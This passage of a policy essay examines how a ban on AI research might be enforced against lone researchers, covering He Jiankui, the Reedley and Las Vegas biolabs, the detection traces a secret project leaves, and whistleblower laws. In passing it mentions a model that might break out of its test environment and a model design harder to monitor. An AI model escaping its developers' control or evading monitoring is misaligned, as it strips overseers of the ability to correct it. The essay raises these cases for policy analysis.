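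In 2023 China's science ministry and nine other bodies issued broader ethics rules that require institutions doing ethically sensitive research in life sciences, medicine or AI to set up a review committee. People without an institution must ask an outside committee to review their work. Independent experts must do a second review of some projects, including basic research that edits human embryos, AI systems that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health. The list of projects that need this second review has no separate category for research on making general-purpose models more capable.

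The requirement for people without an institution goes further than most AI rules, but it works only if they ask for a review. He Jiankui seems to have responded to an earlier requirement by forging a review. Forgery would have been riskier if other people could have contacted a committee directly to confirm that it had approved a project. Porteus, for example, could have checked the approval that He Jiankui told him about.

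Some Chinese researchers welcomed a clear warning. One told Scientific American (*What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*, 2019) that if he were new to the field, the case would have alerted him to the consequences of violations. Another feared it might become harder to get approval for gene editing in adult cells, which doesn't raise the same ethical problems.

### His return to research

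He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and soon tried to return to science. That November he posted photographs of what he called the first day of his new laboratory (Fortune, 2023). Hong Kong granted him a visa in February 2023, then revoked it and began a criminal investigation into whether he had lied on the application. In September a private university in Wuhan appointed him to head a new institute of genetic medicine.

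At first he talked mostly about treating people who were already ill. He told NPR (2023) that more than 2,000 people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, had asked him to develop a therapy. By the following spring he had resumed research on embryos, as he told a Japanese newspaper in an interview summarised by the Genetic Literacy Project (2024). He said he was following international rules and predicted that society would "eventually accept" the technology.

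The Genetic Literacy Project (2024) reported in August that He Jiankui was in the southern province of Hainan, funded by Chinese and American companies that he would not name. He said he planned to use only mice, monkeys and embryos that could not develop into a baby. Some people had offered to pay for him to continue his earlier work in countries with lax rules, but he had turned them down.

He later became more interested in working abroad. In January 2025 he told John Connolly of The Spectator that experiments on cells and animals would take two years, and that he would then be ready for trials in people, including embryo editing. The aim was to prevent Alzheimer's disease. Al-Sibai's *Rogue Scientist Who Gene-Hacked Human Babies Gear Up for More Human Experiments* reports that he told The Wall Street Journal that South Africa was a possible place for such trials. He also said that he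 had nobody to apologise to so far.

It is hard to tell how much of this is real. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of germline editing, he admitted that he had no laboratory in Beijing, although he had posted photographs that suggested otherwise. He also said that he had no academic position and that the Chinese government had confiscated his passport.

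Losing a passport seriously hinders someone who needs patients and a clinic in another country, but it would matter much less to an AI researcher, who could send code to a laboratory abroad or rent its chips over the internet. A prison sentence and a ban on reproductive work have apparently kept He Jiankui from creating more edited children, but they have not changed his aims or stopped others from offering to fund them.

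Meanwhile, embryo editing has become more respectable among investors. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Silicon Valley venture capitalists had taken an interest, although mainstream scientific organisations still opposed any attempt to create more edited children. The American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics are openly pursuing the technology. In June 2026, some scientists worried that new research editing human embryos at the single-cell stage would "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026).

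A colleague who hears about a secret embryo project today may therefore find it less shocking than Porteus did in 2018 and be less inclined to report it. The same could happen during a long halt on AI research, especially if companies were lobbying to end it and the researcher's work seemed likely to become legal again within a few years.

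## How hidden work is found when no colleague reports it

He Jiankui's confidants kept quiet, and he revealed the work himself because he wanted credit. If a lone researcher confides in nobody and wants no credit, investigators have only physical and financial traces to go on. Such traces eventually led to the discovery of an unlicensed laboratory in California. Its owner, Jia Bei Zhu, was a businessman selling bad medical tests, not a scientist defying a ban, but he kept pathogens in an ordinary warehouse for years, and none of his employees seems to have reported him.

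### The laboratory behind the garden hose

Zhu's company, Universal Meditech, was in a Fresno business park by 2018. According to Prado's *Reedley Lab Update* (2023), a county presentation, a small fire broke out there in August 2020. An inspector visited five days later and faulted the company for storing ethanol without a hazardous-materials plan, but almost two years passed before anyone exposed the company.

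*Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, describes how a customer exposed a biolab in mid-2022. The customer, who had bought the company's COVID-19 tests, sued and obtained a court-ordered inspection, which found a dirty warehouse that could not have made the tests. The refrigerators held pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, and the animal room was open to the rest of the building. Zhu, the operator, tried to escape the lawsuit by moving to Reedley, a nearby town of 26,000 people, and renaming the company.

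Reedley discovered a hidden lab by accident. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced the town's building code, noticed a green garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to have been empty for over a decade. She knocked, and the people inside let her in. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, she saw thousands of vials, about 1,000 genetically altered mice, and workers in lab coats packing goods. Many vials were unlabelled or labelled in code, but Harper recognised "HIV" on some.

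She told the county and the FBI. About two months later the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. Local officials got a warrant and searched the building in March 2023. In May the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent a team, which did no testing but used the labels to list at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including those that cause tuberculosis and malaria.

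The House committee called the CDC's refusal to test the samples "baffling". The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek. During the clean-up, local officials reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", but the containers inside did not carry that name, and the committee had no photograph of the label. The officials destroyed the samples that summer under a court order, so the freezer's contents can no longer be identified.

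Federal agencies later concluded that the pathogens and animals were left over from a failed attempt to make COVID tests and had posed no risk to people. The House committee had found no clear purpose for them. The agencies' explanation is more plausible because the company sold test kits, but it presumably rests on documents and witnesses, since the CDC had not tested the vials.

Zhu deliberately hired people who would not ask questions, including phone salespeople, supermarket workers and stay-at-home parents. Several testified that they knew it was wrong to lie to customers but were afraid of Zhu and of losing their jobs. He Jiankui's confidants understood gene editing well enough to judge the danger, but few of Zhu's employees could have judged whether a refrigerator full of vials was unusual for a medical company. A lone AI researcher who used software agents as helpers would have nobody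 to intimidate or deceive.

### The garage in Las Vegas

Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023, and he has been in custody since. By then, some of his equipment was in Nevada. *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), slides from the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center (SNCTC), describes an attempt to open another laboratory in Las Vegas. Items from California went to an unlicensed site there and to a house, and in late 2023 someone moved items from one Las Vegas address to another.

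A property manager rented out rooms in one of the houses to short-term guests. In April 2025 a cleaner went into the garage, which was usually locked, and saw refrigerators, beakers of reddish liquid and what she took to be a centrifuge. Citing police documents, Pezenik (2026) reports in *Housecleaner said multiple illnesses tied to Las Vegas house* that she and a handyman became seriously ill after going in. The cleaner contacted the authorities in January 2026, nine months later.

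Police and FBI agents searched the house at the end of that month and removed 1,266 samples. The Nevada slides report tests on only 15, which found influenza A and B. In March the FBI said many of the materials had deteriorated too much to identify with certainty. The slides also list evidence of test-kit fraud. Home tests commonly target influenza viruses, so what investigators have identified largely fits the remains of a test-kit business.

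Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, said that anyone could have linked Zhu to the house with an online search of public records, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026). A company connected to Zhu owned the house, and the equipment stayed in Las Vegas for more than two years after his arrest. Police also counted more than 460 calls in a year between Zhu, who was in jail, and the property manager. Zhu's lawyer denies that he was involved in any laboratory in Las Vegas.

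### Rules that missed a private laboratory

The Federal Select Agent Program is the only federal biosafety law in the United States with enforceable penalties, according to Howell (2026) in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*. It covers a short list of the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and ricin. Most other rules are voluntary guidance or apply only to federally funded research. Howell estimates that the private sector does roughly a quarter of American pathogen research.

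Zhu ran a private company, and the pathogens the CDC identified from the labels were not on the select-agent list. He bought some of them from American laboratories. The House committee points out that Americans must show photo identification to buy medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine, but not to buy most pathogens. When the county offered to pay for tests, a CDC official replied that most of the identified material fell outside the agency's authority.

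So Reedley's officials had to rely on laws written for other purposes. The hose broke the building code, which gave Harper a reason to knock. A court later let officials destroy the contents as a public nuisance, and a decades-old city ordinance helped the city recover the $350,000 cost of the clean-up. A court only recently dismissed a $30 million lawsuit against the city and county over the destroyed materials. The city of Fresno and Fresno County have since adopted their own rules for private laboratories. In February 2026, two bills in Congress prompted by the case were still with a subcommittee. The Nevada slides also describe unclear authority to regulate or investigate as a problem.

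A halt on AI research could leave the same gap if it relied on grant conditions or a register of large developers. A local official who found two servers in a garage would also have less evidence than Harper did. Harper needed no training in biology to be alarmed by a label that read "HIV", but a layperson cannot tell from looking at a server that the work on it is forbidden, and owning the chips would be legal.

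In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts: one of conspiracy, eight of wire fraud, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of lying to the Food and Drug Administration. He had sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million. None of the charges concerned the pathogens or the running of a hidden laboratory, which surprised Zieba, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). Prosecutors relied on existing laws, as the Chinese court did when it convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence.

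Zhu could face nearly 30 years in prison. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that the court has postponed his sentencing twice, from August to October and then to 14 December 2026. The court also scheduled a motion for a new trial for 16 November. On 9 November, almost four years after Harper saw the hose, state officials were due to remove the last test kits for destruction (KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today*).

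### Staff who misused their employers' computers

An employee who continues forbidden AI research on company hardware would not produce the smells, waste and sick mice found at Zhu's laboratory. A closer precedent comes from the Federal Nuclear Center in Sarov, a closed Russian city. In February 2018, Russian officials announced that staff there had used the centre's supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by performing huge numbers of calculations.

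The centre kept this computer off the internet for security. Fortune (2018) reports that the security department received a warning when the scientists went online. By then they had probably been mining for some time. The mining took place between May and September 2017, mostly at night and on computers nobody else was using, according to court documents cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). A defence lawyer said the men had written software to avoid detection and "were not detained on the first day" (The Moscow Times, 2019). The city's court convicted three employees, and its documents put the damage to the centre at $17,700.

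The internet connection, rather than the months of heavy computing, seems to have exposed the miners. Miners have to go online to collect their money, but an AI experiment can run entirely on an isolated cluster. The employee would need a connection only to take the results home. Copying a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each means moving 140 gigabytes, and a company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing that. But a new training method might be short enough to write on one page or memorize.

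The Sarov supercomputer reportedly performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A single H100 now reaches that speed, though in less precise arithmetic. Computing that once required a national laboratory's machine therefore takes up only a tiny part of an AI company's cluster, which makes it easier to overlook.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for deliberately interfering with another team's AI model training. It denied reports that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance did not fully explain in public how it had identified the intern, but the disruption probably led to the discovery by giving other people a reason to investigate. Someone who quietly used idle chips would cause no disruption for colleagues to investigate, so the employer would have to notice the unexplained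 job in its own records.

### What a private AI project would leave behind

Zhu also left plenty of records, but records are of little use for finding someone unless an official has a reason to read them. The House committee found over $1.3 million in unexplained transfers from Chinese banks, invoices for imported test kits, and wiring altered to power more than 30 refrigerators and freezers. Investigators pieced most of this together after the discovery. A dissatisfied customer, a building inspector and a cleaner exposed his sites, and none of them was looking for a secret laboratory.

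The table compares the traces in Zhu's case with those of the engineer who continues AI research on sixteen H100s. The ratings are rough judgements that assume today's laws.

| Trace | In Zhu's case | For the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Pathogens from American suppliers, which raised no alarm | Weak: about $500,000 of chips, but only an ordinary invoice |
| Power | Illegal rewiring for the freezers | Fairly strong in a house, weak in business premises |
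| Cloud bills | None known | Very weak for one experiment, moderate for a year of constant use |
| Payments | Unexplained transfers from abroad | Weak if the money is the engineer's own |
| Publications | None | Strong, but only if the engineer publishes |
| Customers | The lawsuit that exposed the Fresno site | Strong, but only if the engineer sells something |

Purchases would become the best of these traces if governments adopted a chip registry and customer checks, because it is unusual for a private person to own sixteen data-centre chips. But a registry would not cover chips bought before it began unless owners had to declare them.

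Servers that would go unnoticed in a city's total electricity use can stand out in a single house. Two servers drawing a total of 20 kilowatts around the clock use about 175,000 kilowatt-hours a year, more than fifteen times as much as an average American household. A utility company could easily pick out such a house, but the same consumption would look normal in a small factory or a restaurant, and even in a house it might come from legal cryptocurrency mining. The servers also turn nearly all that electricity into heat, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2001, in a case about a man growing cannabis under lamps, that police generally need a warrant to scan a home for heat, so they would first need some other reason for suspicion.

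Renting chips leaves a clearer record with the provider, but the size of the bill depends on the work. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting sixteen H100s for a year would cost about $350,000. But 10²¹ FLOP, which would have been enough for about half of the methods Barnett studied, takes only about 700 chip-hours and costs around $1,700. Thousands of students and small companies have bills of that size, so the provider could not identify anyone from the amount alone.

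Publications reveal the most about hidden work, because a published method shows what its author has been doing. A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb. Under a ban on AI research, an expert's silence would be very weak evidence of secret work, because everyone who obeyed the ban would stop publishing too.

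Weak traces accumulate the longer the work goes on. Suppose that together they give the authorities a 5% chance each year of finding a particular project. The chance of finding it would be about 40% within ten years and 64% within twenty. This is some comfort to supporters of a halt lasting decades, who fear slow, persistent work. But if a person needs only six months to find a better training method, the chance of catching them in time would be between 2% and 3%.

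### How to measure the detection rate

The 5% is invented, and nobody can estimate the real figure from the known cases, which exclude projects that stayed hidden. The House committee acknowledges that nobody knows how many other unknown laboratories there are in the United States.

Investigators can estimate how many projects they have missed by comparing two independent methods of detection, as biologists do when they count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. Suppose that chip-sale records lead investigators to 20 secret projects and tips lead them to 15, with three projects on both lists. The tips picked up three of the 20 projects found through sales, or 15%. If they picked up the same share of all projects, there are about 100, of which investigators have found 32. The estimate fails if one method affects the other. For example, Zhu moved to Reedley because of the lawsuit,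 so the first exposure partly led to the discovery of the hose. The method also needs dozens of real violations to give a useful estimate.

A government could hide some projects itself to learn sooner how well its detection methods work. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, has tested other controls this way. In 2007 it reported that its investigators had obtained a genuine radioactive materials licence for a company that existed only on paper.

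For AI, an independent evaluator could give forty experienced engineers sixteen H100s each, or the money to rent them, and ask them to spend six months secretly doing harmless research that leaves the same traces as forbidden work. Some would work from home, others in business premises or through cloud accounts. The agencies responsible for detection would know a test was under way but not who was taking part. The evaluator would record how many projects the agencies found, how long each took to find, which trace led to it, and how many innocent people were investigated. The computing would cost about $7 million, and the same engineers could take part in the experiment on whether individuals can discover new training methods.

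Forty projects would be enough to settle the larger disagreements. If the agencies found none, the true detection rate over six months would very probably be below about 7%, and a government could not rely on physical and financial traces to enforce a ban. If they found ten, the rate would probably be between 13% and 41%, which might deter people with careers to lose. The engineers should be free to tell friends and family whatever a real offender might tell them, because a test that forbade all talk would leave out people like the cleaner in Las Vegas. A volunteer with official permission has less reason to be careful than someone facing prison, so the agencies would probably catch real offenders less often than volunteers.

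## Whether whistleblowers will report

Electricity bills and chip sales may take years to reveal a secret project, while a friend who knows about it could report it with one phone call. How much this helps depends on how many people know and how likely each of them is to speak. Suppose that n people know, and that each has a chance p of reporting it in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports within the year is

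1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that one person stays silent, and its nth power is the chance that everyone does.

| People who know | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

If each person who knows about the work has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, work that fifty people know about will probably be reported within a year, while a researcher who has told only one trusted friend is unlikely to be reported in that time.

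The physicist David Robert Grimes used a model of this kind in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret. He estimated p from three real secrets that came out, choosing for each the value that gave it an even chance of lasting as long as it did. One was PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. It had lasted about six years, and up to 30,000 people might have known about it, so p was about four in a million. Another was a scandal over flawed forensic evidence at the FBI, which involved about 500 people over six years, so p was about 245 in a million. A secret shared by fifty people would have a 0.02% chance of coming out each year at the PRISM rate and a 1.2% chance at the FBI rate, instead of 92%.

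Grimes counted everyone who might have known, which makes p look smaller than it was. He could also only use secrets that had come out, which makes p look larger. His cases involved large government agencies, so they are weak evidence of what a lone researcher's friends would do. The 5% is only an illustration.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but people who know the same secret often have the same reasons for keeping it. The researcher chose them, so they probably like the researcher and may also think the ban is foolish. Any vagueness in the law affects all of them, and each may expect somebody closer to the work to act. He Jiankui's sixty or so confidants shared several of these reasons.

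Suppose that half of all such circles of friends never report anything, while in the other half each person has a 10% chance of reporting. The average is still 5%, but the chance that a secret shared by fifty people comes out falls from 92% to 50%. For a secret shared by five people, the chance falls only from 23% to 20%. Shared loyalty therefore matters most in large conspiracies. Whether a lone researcher's secret comes out depends much more on p, the average chance that a person who knows will report it, and a government may be able to raise p.

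### Who reports, and why

The best evidence on who exposes wrongdoing comes from companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In 82% of the cases where an employee's name became public, that person said that after speaking up they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

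Money seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets a person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, often millions of dollars. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, which could explain some of the gap. Dyck and colleagues found no comparable effect of reputation on employees.

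The SEC has run a similar reward programme since Congress created it in 2010. Scher proposes it as a model for rewarding people who report secret AI projects. The programme pays informants 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects and has paid out more than $2 billion. Informants can stay anonymous, and the law forbids employers from retaliating against them.

Rewards don't motivate everyone. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) put hypothetical cases of misconduct to more than 2,000 people and found that offering money could reduce reporting when people already felt a moral duty to report. A small payment may make reporting feel like a poorly paid job instead of an act of conscience. A friend who is worried about the engineer's safety, or everyone's, might feel insulted by the offer.

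People report misconduct much more readily to a manager than to the state. The Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey* of 2013 questioned more than 6,000 American workers. Of those who had seen misconduct at work, 63% said they had reported it, nearly always inside the company. People tend to exaggerate their courage in surveys, and much of this misconduct was minor. Still, colleagues are more likely to report an employee who secretly continues forbidden research on the company's machines than friends are to report the engineer who does it at home, because colleagues can tell a manager who wants to know and don't have to involve the police.

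Colleagues and friends can report only what they know, and a person working alone might tell nobody. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined this in a much more dangerous group, 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist acts alone or nearly alone. In about 64% of cases, the offender had told family or friends that they intended to do something of the kind. In 59%, they had made a statement in public or in a letter beforehand. Some of these people are in the data only because the police stopped them after a tip, so the true share who talk is probably lower.

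An AI researcher may find it even harder to keep quiet. Someone who believes the work is harmless and the ban mistaken has less reason to be ashamed, and people like to tell their friends when they solve a hard problem. But the friends would also be less alarmed, because a new way to train a model sounds like an ordinary hobby, whereas a relative who hears about a bomb knows that people could die. If 64% of lone researchers each told three people, and each of those people had a 5% chance of reporting them, only about 9% of the researchers would be reported in a year.

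Relatives sometimes report a person they love. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs over 17 years while living alone in a cabin. He told nobody, and the FBI found him only after newspapers published his manifesto in 1995. His brother David and David's wife recognised the ideas and some of the phrases. David went to the FBI, which had promised him confidentiality, but his name leaked almost at once. A former colleague might similarly recognise who wrote an anonymous AI paper from the style or the choice of experiments, and would want to be sure that an agency could keep their name secret.

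### What AI whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53 gives AI workers some protection, but mainly in large companies. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify. Protection for Anthropic's staff may depend on whether any of its models exceeded that threshold, since most of this year's did not.

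The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people this includes. LawAI thinks it could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Contractors don't qualify, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in new models. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but an amendment removed them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late changes like this for weakening the safeguards that campaigners had wanted.

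A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI objects that nobody can calculate the effects of a new danger that precisely, so an employee who expects a serious but smaller accident may keep quiet.

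The report has to go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The largest developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI compares with a maximum of $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

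An engineer with sixteen H100s would use far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so SB 53's whistleblower section would not apply to that project. California's older whistleblower law would be more useful because it covers employees in every industry who tell the government about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. If the state had banned the research, this law could protect a clerk at a cloud company who reported a customer, or a paid assistant who reported the engineer. It would not protect a friend whose job has no connection to the work.

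European law protects more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, volunteers, former staff and suppliers' workers, as long as they learned about the violation through work. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of a report, whom SB 53 leaves out, according to LawAI. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to violations of the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened a secure channel for reporting such violations anonymously in any official EU language. The channel is mainly for people with a professional connection to a company that supplies general-purpose models. The AI Act largely exempts research on models that nobody has put on the market, so an informant might have no violation to report while the engineer kept the work private.

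The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment was still waiting for a vote in August, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described the defence bill as the proposal's best chance of passing. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

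Grassley's bill would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had protection on that basis for decades, and courts have not required them to foresee a catastrophe. The version in the defence bill also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who had realised before July that a model might break out of its test environment. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person for warning the government.

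The table applies these laws to three people who might learn about the engineer's project. It assumes that a law has banned the research.

| Law | A friend | An employee of a supplier | A former colleague still at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | Only for reports about the company |
| California's older law | No | Probably | Probably |
| EU directive | No | Yes, if the ban is EU law it covers and they learned of the work through their job | Yes, on the same conditions |
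| Federal bill (not passed by August 2026) | No | Perhaps, if they work on AI | Perhaps |

The friend's column looks worse than it is, because these laws mostly stop employers from punishing staff, and the engineer can't fire a friend. A friend who reports the engineer risks losing the friendship and perhaps being sued, or prosecuted for having helped with the work. The friend also needs somewhere to report. According to the summary of *SB 53*, California's Office of Emergency Services must let anyone report a critical safety incident, but in most cases an incident counts only once it has done harm. A useful office for reporting lone researchers would accept tips about forbidden work before it did harm, keep the informant's name secret, and tell a worried friend what was illegal.

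### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Whether employees use a legal protection depends partly on what they see happen to others. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law had offered him little protection, and a $10,000 fine looks small compared with what he stood to lose.

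A more disputed case is OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety staff, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Wright (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ousts Three Safety Researchers for Allegedly Mishandling 'Sensitive Information'*. They allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation.

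Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes and had coined the word "pacing" for slowing frontier development. The employees' July statement had adopted the word.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied telling the press about a new OpenAI model design that was supposedly harder to monitor, and said that the article had undermined their work. They said that OpenAI had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni, they said, had been working with other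 companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. He had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and had understood that senior people supported him.

Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. The letter says that OpenAI's IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

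Korbak said that OpenAI gave him only one reason for his firing, orally, which was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext.

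OpenAI rejected this account and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with the outside evaluator, as reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three did, and METR declined to comment to NPR.

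The two sides disagree most about how the dismissals affected the remaining staff. The letter claims that the dismissals, and the rumours that followed, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. It argues that if conduct that was normal in September was a reason for dismissal in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Neither side has published any measurement of this effect, and the three people dismissed are not neutral witnesses. But some chilling effect seems likely whoever is right about the facts, because the remaining staff can't be sure of avoiding a mistake they can't identify. A company may have good legal reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private, but it could still publish clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators, which the letter also asks for.

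The three were talking to outsiders as part of their jobs, and none had secretly reported the company to a regulator. SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient, so an employee who told METR about a grave danger might have no protection under that law, even though METR's researchers could understand the warning better than most officials.

An employee's risk of retaliation for reporting a breach of a shutdown depends partly on whom they report. A company that had sincerely stopped a project would want to know if an employee was secretly continuing it, and would have no reason to punish the person who reported it. The risk is greater if managers are quietly tolerating the work, or if the informant had to look at restricted files to be sure. If fear halved each of five colleagues' chance of reporting within a year from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that at least one of them would report would fall from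 23% to 12%.

### False reports, grudges and offenders without money

Any office that invites reports will get many useless ones. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. It gave rewards to 47 people that year, mostly for tips from earlier years. Reports about AI might be worse, because a neighbour can't tell forbidden research from a student's course project.

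Investigators could filter out many false reports by checking each one against records before they search anyone's home. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are true, and checks each against records of chip purchases, cloud accounts and electricity use. If the records support 80% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones, 65 reports remain, of which 16 are true. The share of true reports rises from one in 50 to about one in four. That is still too low to justify a search without further evidence, but investigators could look closely at 65 cases.

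Personal grudges are harder to filter out. A former partner or a rival may know enough about the engineer to invent a convincing story, and might welcome a police search. But people with grudges also report real crimes, and they may be the only ones willing to. Most whistleblower laws therefore protect informants who had good reason to believe their report, whatever their motive. SB 53 uses this standard for protection against retaliation, but an employee only needs to act "in good faith" to use the anonymous channel. LawAI notes that someone who used the channel honestly could still fail the stricter test, and would then have no claim under the retaliation section if the company identified and punished them.

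The best safeguard against malicious reports is probably to penalize people who knowingly make false ones and compensate those they harm. The penalty should not cover honest mistakes, or it would frighten off the hesitant friend whom the agency most needs to hear from. If a report is anonymous, the agency cannot question the informant or punish a lie. It could treat such a report as a reason to check records, but never as sufficient grounds for a search.

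Rewards based on fines would fail against most lone researchers. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and only when the sanctions in a case exceed $1 million. The Chinese court fined He Jiankui about $430,000, so a programme with the same rules would have paid an informant nothing. Without the minimum, the reward would have been between $43,000 and $129,000, and only if He Jiankui had paid the fine. An engineer who has spent $500,000 in savings on chips may have little left to collect.

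A government could instead pay a fixed reward from public funds, as the US State Department does for information on wanted terrorists. Ten $1 million rewards a year would cost less than almost any other way of looking for lone researchers. However, a fixed reward might tempt someone to encourage a friend to break the ban and then report them, or to delay reporting until the project looked serious enough to qualify. Paying only for violations that investigators confirm, and paying more for early reports, would reduce both problems. Researchers would also have to consider whether each friend might report them for the money, which might discourage them from recruiting helpers even if nobody ever claimed a reward.

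### How to find out how often insiders report

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The summaries won't include how many people knew something and kept quiet. Ten reports could come from ten people who saw a problem or from ten out of a thousand, so nobody will be able to calculate p from the summaries.

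It is hard to estimate from past cases how often people report secret projects, because projects that stayed secret are missing from the record. Relying on the ones exposed by a tip would make people look too willing to report. Dyck, Morse and Zingales addressed a similar problem in later work on fraud. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to expose old frauds. By comparing those clients with other companies, they estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. No comparable event has yet forced a whole group of AI researchers to open their records.

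A company could measure reporting with a planned test, much as many companies send staff fake phishing emails and count the reports. One trusted employee in each of forty teams could keep running harmless jobs under the name of a closed project, where about five colleagues can see them. After a month, the company would ask all 200 colleagues what they had noticed and compare their answers with the reports it had received. If everyone noticed and ten reported, the true monthly reporting rate would probably be between about 2% and 9%, or in a somewhat wider range if the reports came from only a few teams. Such clustering would also show how wrong it is to assume that colleagues decide independently whether to report.

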